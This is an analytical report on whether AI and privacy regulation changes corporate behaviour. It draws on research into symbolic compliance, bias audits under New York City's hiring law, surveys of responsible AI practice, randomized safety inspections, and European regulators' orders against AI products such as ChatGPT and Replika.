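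The law did create a market for audits. By November 2024, at least 11 organisations had audited tools from 22 vendors. Before the law, outsiders had little evidence beyond vendors' assurances about how commercial hiring tools treat different groups. The audits produced the first public data on this, which Gerchick and colleagues have combined into a dataset that anyone can use.

The data are not yet good enough to show whether the tools are becoming fairer. Of the 25 reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 had an identifiable successor in 2024. Some employers had posted the new audit at the old web address, leaving the previous results only to people who had saved a copy. Many reports also did not identify the job or the version of the tool, so a better ratio might reflect different applicants or different software.

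Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers pause to measure what their tools do, discuss the results and ask whether they need the tools. They cite some employers who say they have stopped using the tools in the city. Whether this helped applicants depends on the recruiters who took over, and nobody is required to audit those recruiters.

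## Compliance on paper and compliance in substance

An employer with too few real applicants can comply with New York City's law by posting a bias audit of invented data. An employer that commissions a careful audit and then redesigns its hiring also complies. A company that complied may therefore have changed nothing, produced only new documents, changed its practice only while someone was pressing it, or changed its priorities in a way that would outlast the pressure.

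### Four outcomes at one lender

Suppose a lender must assess a new credit-scoring model for bias before using it. The model lowers applicants' scores for gaps in employment, which penalizes women who took parental leave even though they repay their loans as reliably as other customers. Correcting the model would delay its launch by two months.

| Outcome | What happens at the lender | Test |
|---|---|---|
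| No change | It decides that its old checks are enough and launches the model as planned | Compare its files and methods with those from before the duty |
| New documents only | A consultant describes the problem in an 80-page assessment, but nobody corrects the model | Run 10,000 past applications through the model as it was before and after the assessment, and see whether any decisions change |
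| Changed practice under pressure | Engineers correct this model but leave the same fault in another that the authority doesn't examine | Look at what the lender does where the duty does not apply |
| Changed priorities | It pays for tests and delays launches to correct faults, whether or not the law requires it | Wait until the duty lapses, then see whether the tests keep their budget and can still delay a launch |

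None of these tests is conclusive. A lender that had always tested its models well would deserve credit but show no change. An assessment might also change no decisions because the model had no fault. To rule out that explanation, someone could give the assessors a copy of the model with a known fault and see whether they find it and whether anyone then corrects it.

A change in a company's priorities is the hardest to confirm, because it can be seen only once legal pressure eases. When the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, it created a partial test. A lender that cancelled its bias tests in response had been acting under pressure, but one that kept running them may have changed its priorities or may just have been preparing early for the duties.

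Outsiders can rarely run these tests. They usually see the assessment at most, and the lender could produce the same 80 pages whether or not it later corrected the model.

### How procedures come to count as compliance

Producing only new documents is a form of symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the policies, posts and paperwork that a law calls for without changing the practices that lawmakers wanted to change. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, explained in the book *Working Law* (2016) how courts can come to accept this as the real thing. Edelman studied Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work on grounds such as race and sex. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law’s False Promise*, sets out the account in six stages:

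1. Lawmakers pass a vague law. Title VII does not define discrimination or explain how an employer should prevent it.
2. Personnel managers and company lawyers decide what the law means in practice. They tend to see the problem as the risk of a lawsuit rather than as discrimination itself.
3. They create anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and diversity offices, and other companies copy them.
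4. These offices become the place where people apply the law from day to day. An employee takes a complaint to a colleague employed by the company, not to a judge, and managers' concerns, such as efficiency, influence the answer.
5. The company uses its procedures against employees who claim their rights. Some employees give up, and the remaining disputes are about whether the company followed its procedures.
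6. Judges begin by mentioning the procedures, then treat them as relevant, and finally accept their existence as evidence that the company did not discriminate.

Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates. The procedures can still be useful. A complaint procedure symbolises fairness, but it can also give employees a fair hearing. It becomes *merely* symbolic when, for instance, the review board rejects every complaint.

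The Supreme Court encouraged employers to adopt complaint procedures. In 1986 it said that having a procedure does not by itself protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, but suggested that a better procedure might. In 1998 it let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedure. To decide whether an employer took reasonable care, a judge should ask whether the procedure works, but Edelman claims that judges often did not.

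### What judges did with the procedures

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this claim on federal court opinions about employment discrimination and found that judges relied more on employers' procedures as those procedures became common. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to test whether this reliance affected who won. The sample contained 1,024 opinions from 1965 to 1999, roughly every fiftieth one in a legal database. Trained law students recorded how the judges treated 45 kinds of policies, offices and procedures.

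They counted a judge as deferring only if the judge treated a procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether the procedure was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not. In one such case, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee accused a supervisor of harassment. The employer's policy required employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the accused, and did not protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

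Other judges looked more closely. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, an employer said its policy against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The court ruled for the woman, finding that the employer had often ignored the policy for men whose wives worked there and that promoting her would not have broken it anyway.

Deference became more common over time. In the lower federal courts, it occurred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. (Some of this increase was bound to happen, since judges can't defer to procedures that employers have not yet adopted.)

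Employees won at least part of their claim in 43% of the cases. With other features of the case held constant, each procedure that a judge deferred to multiplied the employee's odds of such a win by about 0.33. For an employee who would otherwise have had a 43% chance, the odds fall from 0.75 (0.43 / 0.57) to 0.25, which is a chance of

0.25 / 1.25 = 20%

By the same calculation, a procedure that the judge examined and found adequate reduced the chance to 19%. A procedure the judge had not examined therefore helped the employer almost as much.

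The judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the procedures afterwards to justify it. Krieger and colleagues could not rule this out, but they doubt that it explains everything. The pattern remained when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also remained in 450 cases where the employer had asked for a ruling without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences against the employee. They suspect that many judges drew such inferences without noticing. They cite an experiment in which descriptions of a company's diversity programmes led white people and men to see it as fair to minorities and women, even when other facts showed that it had disadvantaged those groups.

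The opinions are good evidence that judges accepted untested procedures. They are weaker evidence about companies, because they do not show how often those procedures concealed discrimination.

### The same pattern in privacy law

Waldman argues that companies are now doing to privacy law what employers did to Title VII. The evidence comes from interviews with privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers, and from industry conferences, webinars and demonstrations of compliance software.

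Privacy law also contains vague duties. Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection "by design and by default", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer privacy in the United States, did not define "adequate" when it faulted companies for failing to give adequate notice. Waldman found that professionals often interpret such duties as a matter of risk to the company. Privacy risk assessments should cover what could happen to the people in the data, but one lawyer said that many instead cover the risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity.

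An executive in New York told Waldman, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". Eleven of the 13 compliance professionals interviewed agreed. This alone does not prove much, because the GDPR requires companies to keep records and a careful company would want them anyway. The engineers' accounts are more revealing. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

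The FTC has accepted similar paperwork. After a privacy case in 2011, it ordered Google to have an independent assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. The published part of the first report concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. Waldman also writes, citing a 2019 government complaint, that Facebook routinely lied to the FTC in its assessments under a similar order.

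Waldman considers the process incomplete in privacy law, because courts have had less time to rule on the newer statutes. The interviews were also few, and many of the professionals were working hard to protect users. The interviews cannot show how often a company's documents differ from its conduct. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* addresses that question more directly. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The study examined more than 2,500 apps from the Spanish Google Play store and found that companies' privacy policies did not match where they sent the data. A researcher who read only the policies would have underestimated how many companies were breaking the law.

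### Privacy officers with real influence

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) reached a more hopeful conclusion, based on interviews with American chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders. Formal privacy law in the United States was patchy and unclear, yet these officers had considerable power. They belonged to senior management, took part in strategic decisions and spent about half their time dealing with regulators, campaigners and other outsiders.

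The unclear law helped privacy officers because top managers could not look up what to do and relied on an expert instead. One officer's bosses wanted "a wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to work out what that meant. The officers' advice mattered because the FTC was actively bringing cases and shaping the public debate, while state laws forced companies to disclose data breaches and journalists and campaigners publicised failures.

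*Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) compared these American companies with leading ones in Germany, Spain and France. The whole project involved more than 60 interviews. German companies, like the American ones, gave privacy a senior advocate, placed trained staff in business units and raised privacy questions while engineers were still designing a product. Spanish companies left privacy mainly to a central legal staff, French companies gave it uneven attention, and both concentrated on formal reporting requirements. All three European countries based their laws on the same EU directive, so the text of the law cannot explain the difference.

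In Edelman's account, a vague law lets managers put their own concerns first. Bamberger and Mulligan found that a vague law could strengthen the person defending the law's purpose, while detailed requirements could produce box-ticking. They recommend making privacy part of ordinary business decisions instead of leaving it to lawyers at the end, and they even use Edelman's word "managerialization" to describe this.

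Their evidence has limits too. They deliberately chose leaders and did not intend the findings to represent companies in general. Privacy officers also have reason to describe their own work as influential, and the interviews measured influence, not whether companies handled anyone's data more carefully. In terms of the imaginary lender, the interviews suggest at least a change in practice. But the pressure on these companies never went away, so nobody could see whether their new priorities would survive without it.

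### Why both accounts can be true

The two accounts may differ because the researchers spoke to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan concentrated on privacy officers at the most admired companies, while Waldman also interviewed engineers and vendors of compliance software. Both accounts could be true of the same company. A privacy officer may persuade the board to adopt an ambitious policy, which reaches an engineer as a form to complete before a launch. In earlier research, Waldman found that engineers often had a narrower idea of privacy than the officers did, and put speed first.

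Another explanation is what outsiders examine. A vague law gives power to whoever interprets it. If a regulator, journalist or campaigner may challenge the result, managers have reason to listen to an expert who can anticipate the challenge. They need someone who can produce good documents if the only outsider is a judge or official who accepts documents as proof of compliance.

This would also explain why the FTC appears active in one account and credulous in the other. Bamberger and Mulligan distinguish sporadic enforcement that attracts public attention from regular, bureaucratic enforcement that happens out of sight. The FTC's public cases were of the first kind and seem to have strengthened privacy officers. The assessments it received from Google every two years were closer to the second.

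The explanation fits the evidence, but three or four countries are too few to prove it. Germany differs from Spain in many ways besides its regulators, including how companies are organised and how people think about privacy.

### Impact assessments, review boards and paid audits

Most of this evidence comes from employment and privacy law, so applying it to AI requires some guesswork. But impact assessments, internal review boards and paid audits share the features that made the earlier procedures easy to adopt for show. The standard is usually vague, the company controls most of the information, and outsiders see a document rather than the system.

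Timing probably matters most for an impact assessment. *Privacy in Europe* cites research which found that privacy assessments worked better when people did them before the main decisions and had experts inside the project. Once engineers have built a system, few assessors will recommend starting again. If the imaginary lender considers employment gaps before training its model, it can easily choose other data. If it waits until the model is finished, the assessor has to argue for a two-month delay. A lender that buys a finished model is worse off still, because the vendor has already made the main choices.

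Waldman worries that companies will use completed assessments as a defence, but under the GDPR a prior assessment does not excuse unlawful processing. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice also looked beyond formalities and considered how much the lender relied on the credit score.

An internal review board is useful if it can delay or stop a launch and if teams have to consult it early. In Edelman's account, an employer can appoint a diversity officer and give the office no power, and a company could treat an AI review board the same way. A low number of rejected systems could mean that the board approves everything or that teams correct faults before they apply. Following the proposals the board criticised would be more informative than counting rejections, because it would show what the teams changed and who won when they disagreed.

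A company that pays for an audit chooses the auditor and supplies much of the evidence, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to examine the company too closely. In 2014, for example, the FTC took action against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, for failing to recheck all the sites every year as it had promised. In an earlier case against the retailer Toysmart, the FTC had mentioned that the company held a seal from such a certifier, and Waldman thinks this helped give the seals legal standing. Another example is New York's bias auditors, who reported results despite missing data.

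The AI Act contains a similar form of deference, the presumption that providers comply if they follow the harmonised standard on quality management. It is more limited than the deference of American judges, because an authority can still find that the lender's data were biased, and a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination. But an authority with few staff may be tempted to treat good procedures as a sign that the provider complies in other respects. Deng and colleagues urge regulators to put substantive accountability above procedural compliance.

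### Whether procedures for show can gain force

A procedure that a company adopts for show may still end up constraining it. An employee can quote the policy to a manager, a new privacy officer may take the job more seriously than the company intended, and a written promise can become evidence against it in court.

Privacy policies are the best example. Waldman notes that American websites first published them voluntarily, largely to avoid regulation. The FTC then began to treat false statements in these policies as a deceptive business practice, and most of its privacy cases came to be based on promises that companies had broken.

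The post of chief privacy officer also gained importance. A 1994 study of seven American companies had found little leadership on privacy. By the time Bamberger and Mulligan did their interviews, leading companies had given privacy officers senior positions and substantial resources, without any comprehensive new federal law. This supports the idea that a post can become more important over time, but it does not show that the companies first created it for appearances.

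The same privacy policies also show how little may change. Waldman cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policies of every website they visit. In surveys, more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share their data with anyone, so the policy gives them confidence that its contents do not justify.

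The longer record in employment law is discouraging. Judges' deference to employers' procedures increased between 1965 and 1999, when it should have declined if they had gradually learned to tell effective procedures from empty ones. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on Edelman's book, leaves to future research the question of what conditions might make symbolic procedures effective.

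A study by the sociologists Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which Krieger and colleagues cite, may provide part of the answer. Employers that were held accountable for specific goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities ended up with more of them in management. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes had little effect. The lender's 80-page assessment is more like the training than the targets, unless someone has to correct the faults it describes by a fixed date.

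## Whether regulation changes corporate priorities

A company's priorities are what it gives money, staff, time and decision-making power to when its goals conflict. They are clearest when, for example, a bank has to choose between correcting a biased credit model and launching it on time. Researchers can rarely watch a company make such a choice, so they have interviewed employees, asked managers to respond to possible laws, and surveyed companies. Regulators' orders also provide evidence, because outsiders can see whether the product changes. Hardly any of this evidence shows whether a law reduced harm, but a study of workplace safety inspections did measure that in another field.

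### What employees report

Studies of practitioners in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, France, Denmark, Norway and Finland consistently found more awareness of responsible AI than studies elsewhere, according to the review by Deng and colleagues. Many of these practitioners said they knew about it from EU rules, especially the GDPR. In the United States and Britain, people more often first heard of it through a company policy or public debate.

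The law may not be the only reason. German practitioners also mentioned their country's tradition of works councils, and Norwegians mentioned a tradition of involving users in design. In Australia, awareness grew out of the government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles, so a government can evidently raise awareness without a mandate.

Differences between topics are better evidence for the effect of law. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not think fairness or explainability had anything to do with their work. The main concern they raised was privacy, because of the GDPR and a similar Californian law. Privacy, which has the best-known binding rules, also came first in all four studies that have compared how practitioners rank the parts of responsible AI. But one of these studies found that the American public cares even more about privacy than practitioners do, so customers may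 also have had some influence.

Three studies in the review looked at fields such as finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Organisations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it, so the tests remained improvised. In these cases, the law seems to have changed companies' formal requirements more than the resources they committed.

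Employees cite laws to win resources, and they can do so even when a law is only expected. Deng and colleagues found many reports of companies writing policies, creating positions and setting money aside before any authority could enforce the rules. Some practitioners worked with people who had helped draft the AI Act so that their testing tools would fit its requirements.

Such investment may last only as long as the pressure does. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. The interviewees commonly described companies making decisions about responsible AI only in reaction to outside pressure. At a workshop on the early results, participants recommended giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a product, which few of the interviewees seem to have had.

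More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Product teams set the deadlines and budgets, so the people who test for bias often have time only for a superficial check. Start-ups have the greatest difficulty, because they are trying to survive. The newest studies describe more dedicated posts, but also a large remaining staffing gap between responsible AI and ordinary development. The GDPR applied in Europe throughout this period but did not close the gap.

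The three-quarters figure is a share of studies, though, not of companies. Researchers mostly interviewed people who do this work or care about it, and people in most departments would probably say their work deserves more money. The interview studies averaged 27 participants. They can show that employees cite the law when they ask for a budget, but only a controlled experiment could show how large the budget would have been without the law, and the review includes only two such experiments.

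Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has to comply with these laws. All nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Their main finding is unflattering to the industry, so Microsoft's interests probably did not produce it. Readers might be more cautious about the advice that regulators should make rules easier to implement, which would also suit Microsoft, although plenty of independent evidence supports it. Few of the studies deal with generative AI, so they provide little evidence about the companies that develop the largest models.

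### An experiment with 1,245 managers

To find out whether a law causes managers to think differently, researchers can tell some managers about it and not others. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, did this with managers in the United States. The details and figures below come from an earlier version by the same team, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*

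In August 2019, the researchers used an online survey company to recruit managers in healthcare, transport and retail. They received 2,610 responses and kept 1,245 after excluding people who were not managers, worked at businesses with fewer than 50 employees, admitted to not paying full attention or finished implausibly fast. The survey took about seven minutes.

A computer assigned each manager at random to one of five groups of roughly equal size. Everyone read that companies were starting to profit from AI. The control group then read that managers would need to think about bias, safety, privacy and explaining AI decisions, with no mention of law. The other groups each read about one kind of regulation:

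- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed American law that would make large companies disclose how they build AI systems and what effects these have
- the approach of the federal agency responsible for the manager's own industry
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights, which already applies to AI
- California's privacy law, which was about to take effect

All the managers then answered the same questions about how they would use AI, divide an AI budget and rate several ethical issues. Because the managers were assigned to groups at random, the groups should have been alike in other respects. The control group had also just read about the ethical issues, so any difference between the groups' answers should come from the mention of law.

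| What managers read about | Number of business processes in which they would use AI | Share of AI budget for strategy | Issues they rated as more important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed general AI law | 16% lower | 3 points higher | Safety |
| Their industry's regulator | No clear change | 2.2 points higher | Safety, bias, transparency |
| Existing law | Lower, by at least as much | 2.7 points higher | Safety, privacy |
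| California's privacy law | Lower | No change | Safety, privacy |

The researchers made 20 comparisons, covering five ethical issues across four groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of these would look significant by chance even if the texts had no effect. A single result, such as the one for bias, is therefore less convincing than the overall pattern, in which all 20 estimates were positive and all four texts clearly increased concern about safety.

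Managers can rate every issue as important, but when they divide a budget, a larger share for one item means a smaller share for another. Managers who read about the general law gave AI strategy 3 percentage points more of the budget. With a budget of $1 million, that would be $30,000, taken mostly from training employees to use AI and from buying software. They also intended to hire more people to run AI systems. None of the texts clearly changed the size of the whole budget.

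It is doubtful that this extra money would have gone to responsible AI. The 2019 survey offered managers the option of developing an AI strategy "compatible with the company's overall business strategy", with no mention of ethics, although a summary of the published paper describes the money as spending on strategy "including ethical issues". A manager who chose that option might have had in mind testing for bias, or having a lawyer check whether the company was exempt.

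The clearest change was that managers planned to use less AI. On average they would have used it in 3.4 business processes, and reading about the general law lowered this by about half a process. Most of the effect came from companies with revenue below $10 million, which fits the evidence that compliance is a greater burden for small firms. In retail, all four texts reduced planned use by 23% to 28%.

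Lee and colleagues conclude that industry-specific rules discourage AI less than a general law does. The comparison is not quite fair, because the texts that managers read differed in more than scope. Managers in transport read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers and was issuing voluntary guidance. Because that text described light regulation, it is unsurprising that it did not discourage them.

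Using less AI can protect people if managers give up the dangerous uses, but they may give up useful ones instead. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) put people in the role of a manager deciding whether to adopt AI for hiring or lending. They were told how much results differed between men and women or between racial groups, both with the algorithm and under the existing process. Those who also read an argument that bias in AI is inescapable expected more lawsuits and bad publicity, and were more likely to reject the AI in favour of human decisions, even when the AI would have reduced the disparities. Fear of liability can therefore push managers towards the more biased option if that option attracts less attention.

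The managers in both experiments only stated their intentions. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the team behind the first experiment, says this explicitly. Reading a paragraph is also very different from living under a law for years, with lawyers, auditors and competitors who have to obey it too. That experiment is good evidence that mentioning the law makes managers more concerned and cautious, but weak evidence about what they would later pay for.

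### What companies tell surveys

More companies now have responsible AI policies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes results from a survey in which the consulting firm McKinsey asked organisations about their policies and which rules had influenced them.

| Share of organisations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced by the GDPR | 65% | 60% |
| Influenced by ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | Not listed | 36% |
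| Influenced by the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency | Not listed | 33% |
| Influenced by no regulation | 17% | 12% |
| Without any responsible AI policy | 24% | 11% |

The GDPR was still the most common influence seven years after it took effect. The ISO standard and the NIST framework are voluntary, yet about a third of organisations named each of them. Companies may turn to such documents because they contain more practical instructions than a law does. They may also expect a regulator or customer to accept them as proof of good practice.

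The fall from 17% to 12% may be partly due to the longer list of answers. A company that follows only the NIST framework might have ticked "none" in 2024 and "NIST" in 2025 without doing anything differently.

Practice has changed more slowly than policy. The survey also rated the maturity of each organisation's responsible AI work from 1 to 4. At level 2 a company is integrating the basic practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. The average rose from 2 to 2.3, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. So although 89% of organisations had a policy in 2025, most were still working out how to put the practices into effect.

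Jobs that deal specifically with AI governance grew by 17% in 2025. IAPP's *A view from DC* takes this as a sign that the profession is maturing quickly, and says companies are moving responsibility for governance from data teams to dedicated posts. (IAPP is an association for people in this profession, so it has an interest in good news about it.) But this growth doesn't show that companies give governance a higher priority, because their other AI work may have grown faster. For example, if a company goes from six governance staff to seven, an increase of about 17%, and from 100 AI engineers to 150 in the same year, each governance employee has to keep up with about 21 engineers instead of 17.

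The obstacle companies named most often was a lack of knowledge (59%), followed by a lack of budget (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). Companies set their own budgets, so the second figure suggests that they gave other work priority. The third suggests that regulation can hold back the work it is meant to encourage, at least while companies don't know what it requires.

Another survey, the AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), covered 11 sectors in its pilot year and found that many companies were trying out AI faster than they were setting up accountability, training and oversight for it. It also found that some companies had begun to create responsible AI posts and involve their boards.

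All these answers come from the companies, which have reason to describe themselves favourably. Independent measures are less encouraging, though hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. AI use and press attention also grew in 2025, so the increase doesn't show that companies became more careless. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers of large models on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The EU's disclosure duties for these developers began in August 2025, so one might have expected a rise. But the index also added companies and criteria that year, which could explain part of the fall.

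### Safety inspections in California

The best evidence that enforcement can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. California's safety regulator randomly chose some companies in high-injury industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used insurance records from 1996 to 2006 to compare injuries at 409 of these companies with injuries at 409 similar companies that inspectors had not visited, all of them single-site.

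After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% relative to the comparison group, and their cost fell by 26%, according to the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, an official review of the study. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment, payroll, credit ratings or company survival. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, not counting injured workers' lost wages.

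Could inspected companies just have reported fewer injuries? The two figures suggest otherwise. If the number of injuries falls to 90.5% of its old level and their total cost to 74%, the average cost of an injury falls to

74 / 90.5 ≈ 82%

of what it was. A company that wanted to hide injuries would find it easiest to hide minor ones, such as a cut finger, and then the average cost of the rest would go up. This is only a rough check, because both estimates are uncertain.

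The official review rates the evidence as "moderate" rather than high. The regulator chose companies to inspect at random, but the researchers did not know which companies had been in the draw, so they had to build their own comparison group. They matched companies by industry, region and other characteristics, and showed that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. The two groups could still have differed in other ways.

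A later study suggests that the improvement lasts. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, examined a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Five years is long enough to suggest that companies changed their routines rather than just tidying up for the inspector, though they also knew one might return.

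Companies in both groups of the California study had to obey the same safety rules, so the study measured what an inspection adds to an existing law. This makes it most relevant to enforcement, the AI Act's weakest point. It offers little support for the idea that writing a duty into law is enough.

It's also easier to inspect a factory than a hiring tool. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, and the company can fit one the same week. An injured worker knows about the injury and files a claim, which leaves a record that the company does not control. The employer also pays part of the cost through higher insurance premiums, so it gains from preventing injuries. A rejected applicant usually files no claim and costs the vendor nothing. An inspector can find bias only with a statistical test. A 9.5% reduction may therefore be too much to expect from inspecting hiring tools.

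### Products that changed after an order

Regulators have changed AI products quickly by ordering companies to stop using personal data. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and the Garante set out conditions for its return.

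ChatGPT was back in Italy four weeks later. OpenAI had published a clearer explanation of how it used personal data, added a form that let people across Europe object to its use for training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. These real changes to the product also reached people outside Italy. But they were fairly cheap, and OpenAI did not have to retrain its models without the data it had already collected.

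In December 2024 the Garante also fined OpenAI 15 million euros. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. It had made its changes almost 20 months earlier, so the fine cannot have caused them, and a successful appeal would not undo them. OpenAI made the changes because it had lost access to a market. That loss took effect immediately and OpenAI could end it by complying, whereas a fine comes years later and may never have to be paid.

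The Garante had less success with Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend or partner. In February 2023 the regulator banned the app's maker, Luka, from processing Italians' data because the app posed a risk to children and did nothing to keep them out. Luka then added an age check, but when the Garante fined the company 5 million euros in 2025, it found that the check was still inadequate.

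Authorities have also delayed products without a formal ban. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. It began the training in May 2025, after notifying users and giving them a simpler form for objecting. The regulator's intervention delayed the training by almost a year and made it easier for people to refuse. Meta still trained its models on the posts of everyone who didn't object, so its commercial plan changed little.

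These cases show that an order can change a named product within weeks when the authority can describe the change it wants and check that it happened. They are weaker evidence of changed priorities, since each company did roughly what the authority asked and no more. The sample is also skewed, because authorities step in where they expect to win, and newspapers report bans that work more often than letters that companies ignore.

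### Withholding products, lobbying and refusing to sign

A company can also respond to a law by avoiding the market where it applies. When the Garante questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's priorities did not change, but the order may have protected some people's data.

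Larger companies have more often postponed a European launch than cancelled it. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July, after the Irish authority complained that Google had not given it enough information on privacy. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, and brought them to European iPhones in spring 2025. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in 2024 because it considered the rules unpredictable.

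None of these companies cited the AI Act's high-risk duties. Google and Meta were dealing with privacy law, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to open its devices to rivals. A delay can also be a bargaining tool, because European customers who go without a feature may blame their politicians. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company needed the time to make its product lawful or wanted to put pressure on lawmakers.

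Companies also try to change the law. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk, while its chief executive was publicly calling for AI regulation. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The EU then postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring. The late standards gave lawmakers a good reason to postpone them anyway, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying contributed.

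Such lobbying can be very profitable. A 16-month delay would save the hypothetical company, which would spend 1 million euros a year on compliance, about 1.33 million euros. If 40 such companies share the cost of a campaign, they can expect to gain as a group as long as it costs less than 53 million euros multiplied by its probability of success.

But asking for a delay doesn't prove a company is unwilling to comply. A vendor that intends to test its hiring tool properly may want to see the bias standard before it pays for testing. Not all companies oppose regulation either. *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), a survey of managers in Danish firms, found that firms that saw risks in AI were more likely to support regulating it.

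Voluntary codes give different evidence of corporate priorities, because a company can refuse to sign without breaking the law. When the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Most of the other large Western developers signed. But the Commission had promised signatories a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, so a signature may reflect a wish for an easier relationship with the regulator as much as a commitment to safety.

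### After the postponement

Companies' compliance spending after the 2026 postponement should show how much it depended on legal pressure. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the content of the high-risk duties hardly changed. A company that had already hired testers and bought software for the August 2026 deadline could continue that work, slow it down or move the money elsewhere.

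*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were pleased with the delay, which gives them more time to prepare their credit-scoring systems. Their reaction does not show that they cancelled any projects, and financial supervisors also examine their models whatever the AI Act requires.

Nobody appears to have published figures on what companies did with their compliance budgets after the postponement. The surveys in the AI Index and by the AI Company Data Initiative describe 2025, and the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed end in August of that year, three months before the Commission proposed the delay. Consultants and law firms, which earn money from compliance preparations, have been advising clients to continue them.

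A researcher could find out by comparing companies affected by the delay with similar unaffected ones. Suppose vendors of hiring software cut their testing staff from an average of ten to seven, while vendors of warehouse software, which had no high-risk duties to prepare for, went from ten to nine. The postponement would explain roughly two of the three lost posts, and something that affected both groups, such as a weak economy, would explain the third. If both groups lost only one post, the hiring vendors would have kept up their testing without an imminent deadline, which would be the best sign so far that their priorities had changed.

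Launch dates will also be evidence of vendors' priorities. Most systems already on the market will be exempt from the high-risk duties until someone substantially modifies them, so a vendor that cares mainly about avoiding the duties has a reason to release its next hiring tool in November 2027, even if it is unfinished, and then change it as little as possible. If many vendors do this, the law will have changed their priorities for the worse.

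## How mandates can be designed differently, and what each design gives up

The EU exempts older systems from the high-risk duties, which gives vendors a way around the law and an incentive to rush out unfinished tools in November 2027. The EU could remove that incentive by applying the duties to older systems too, but employers would then have to retest or replace software they already use, all by the same date.

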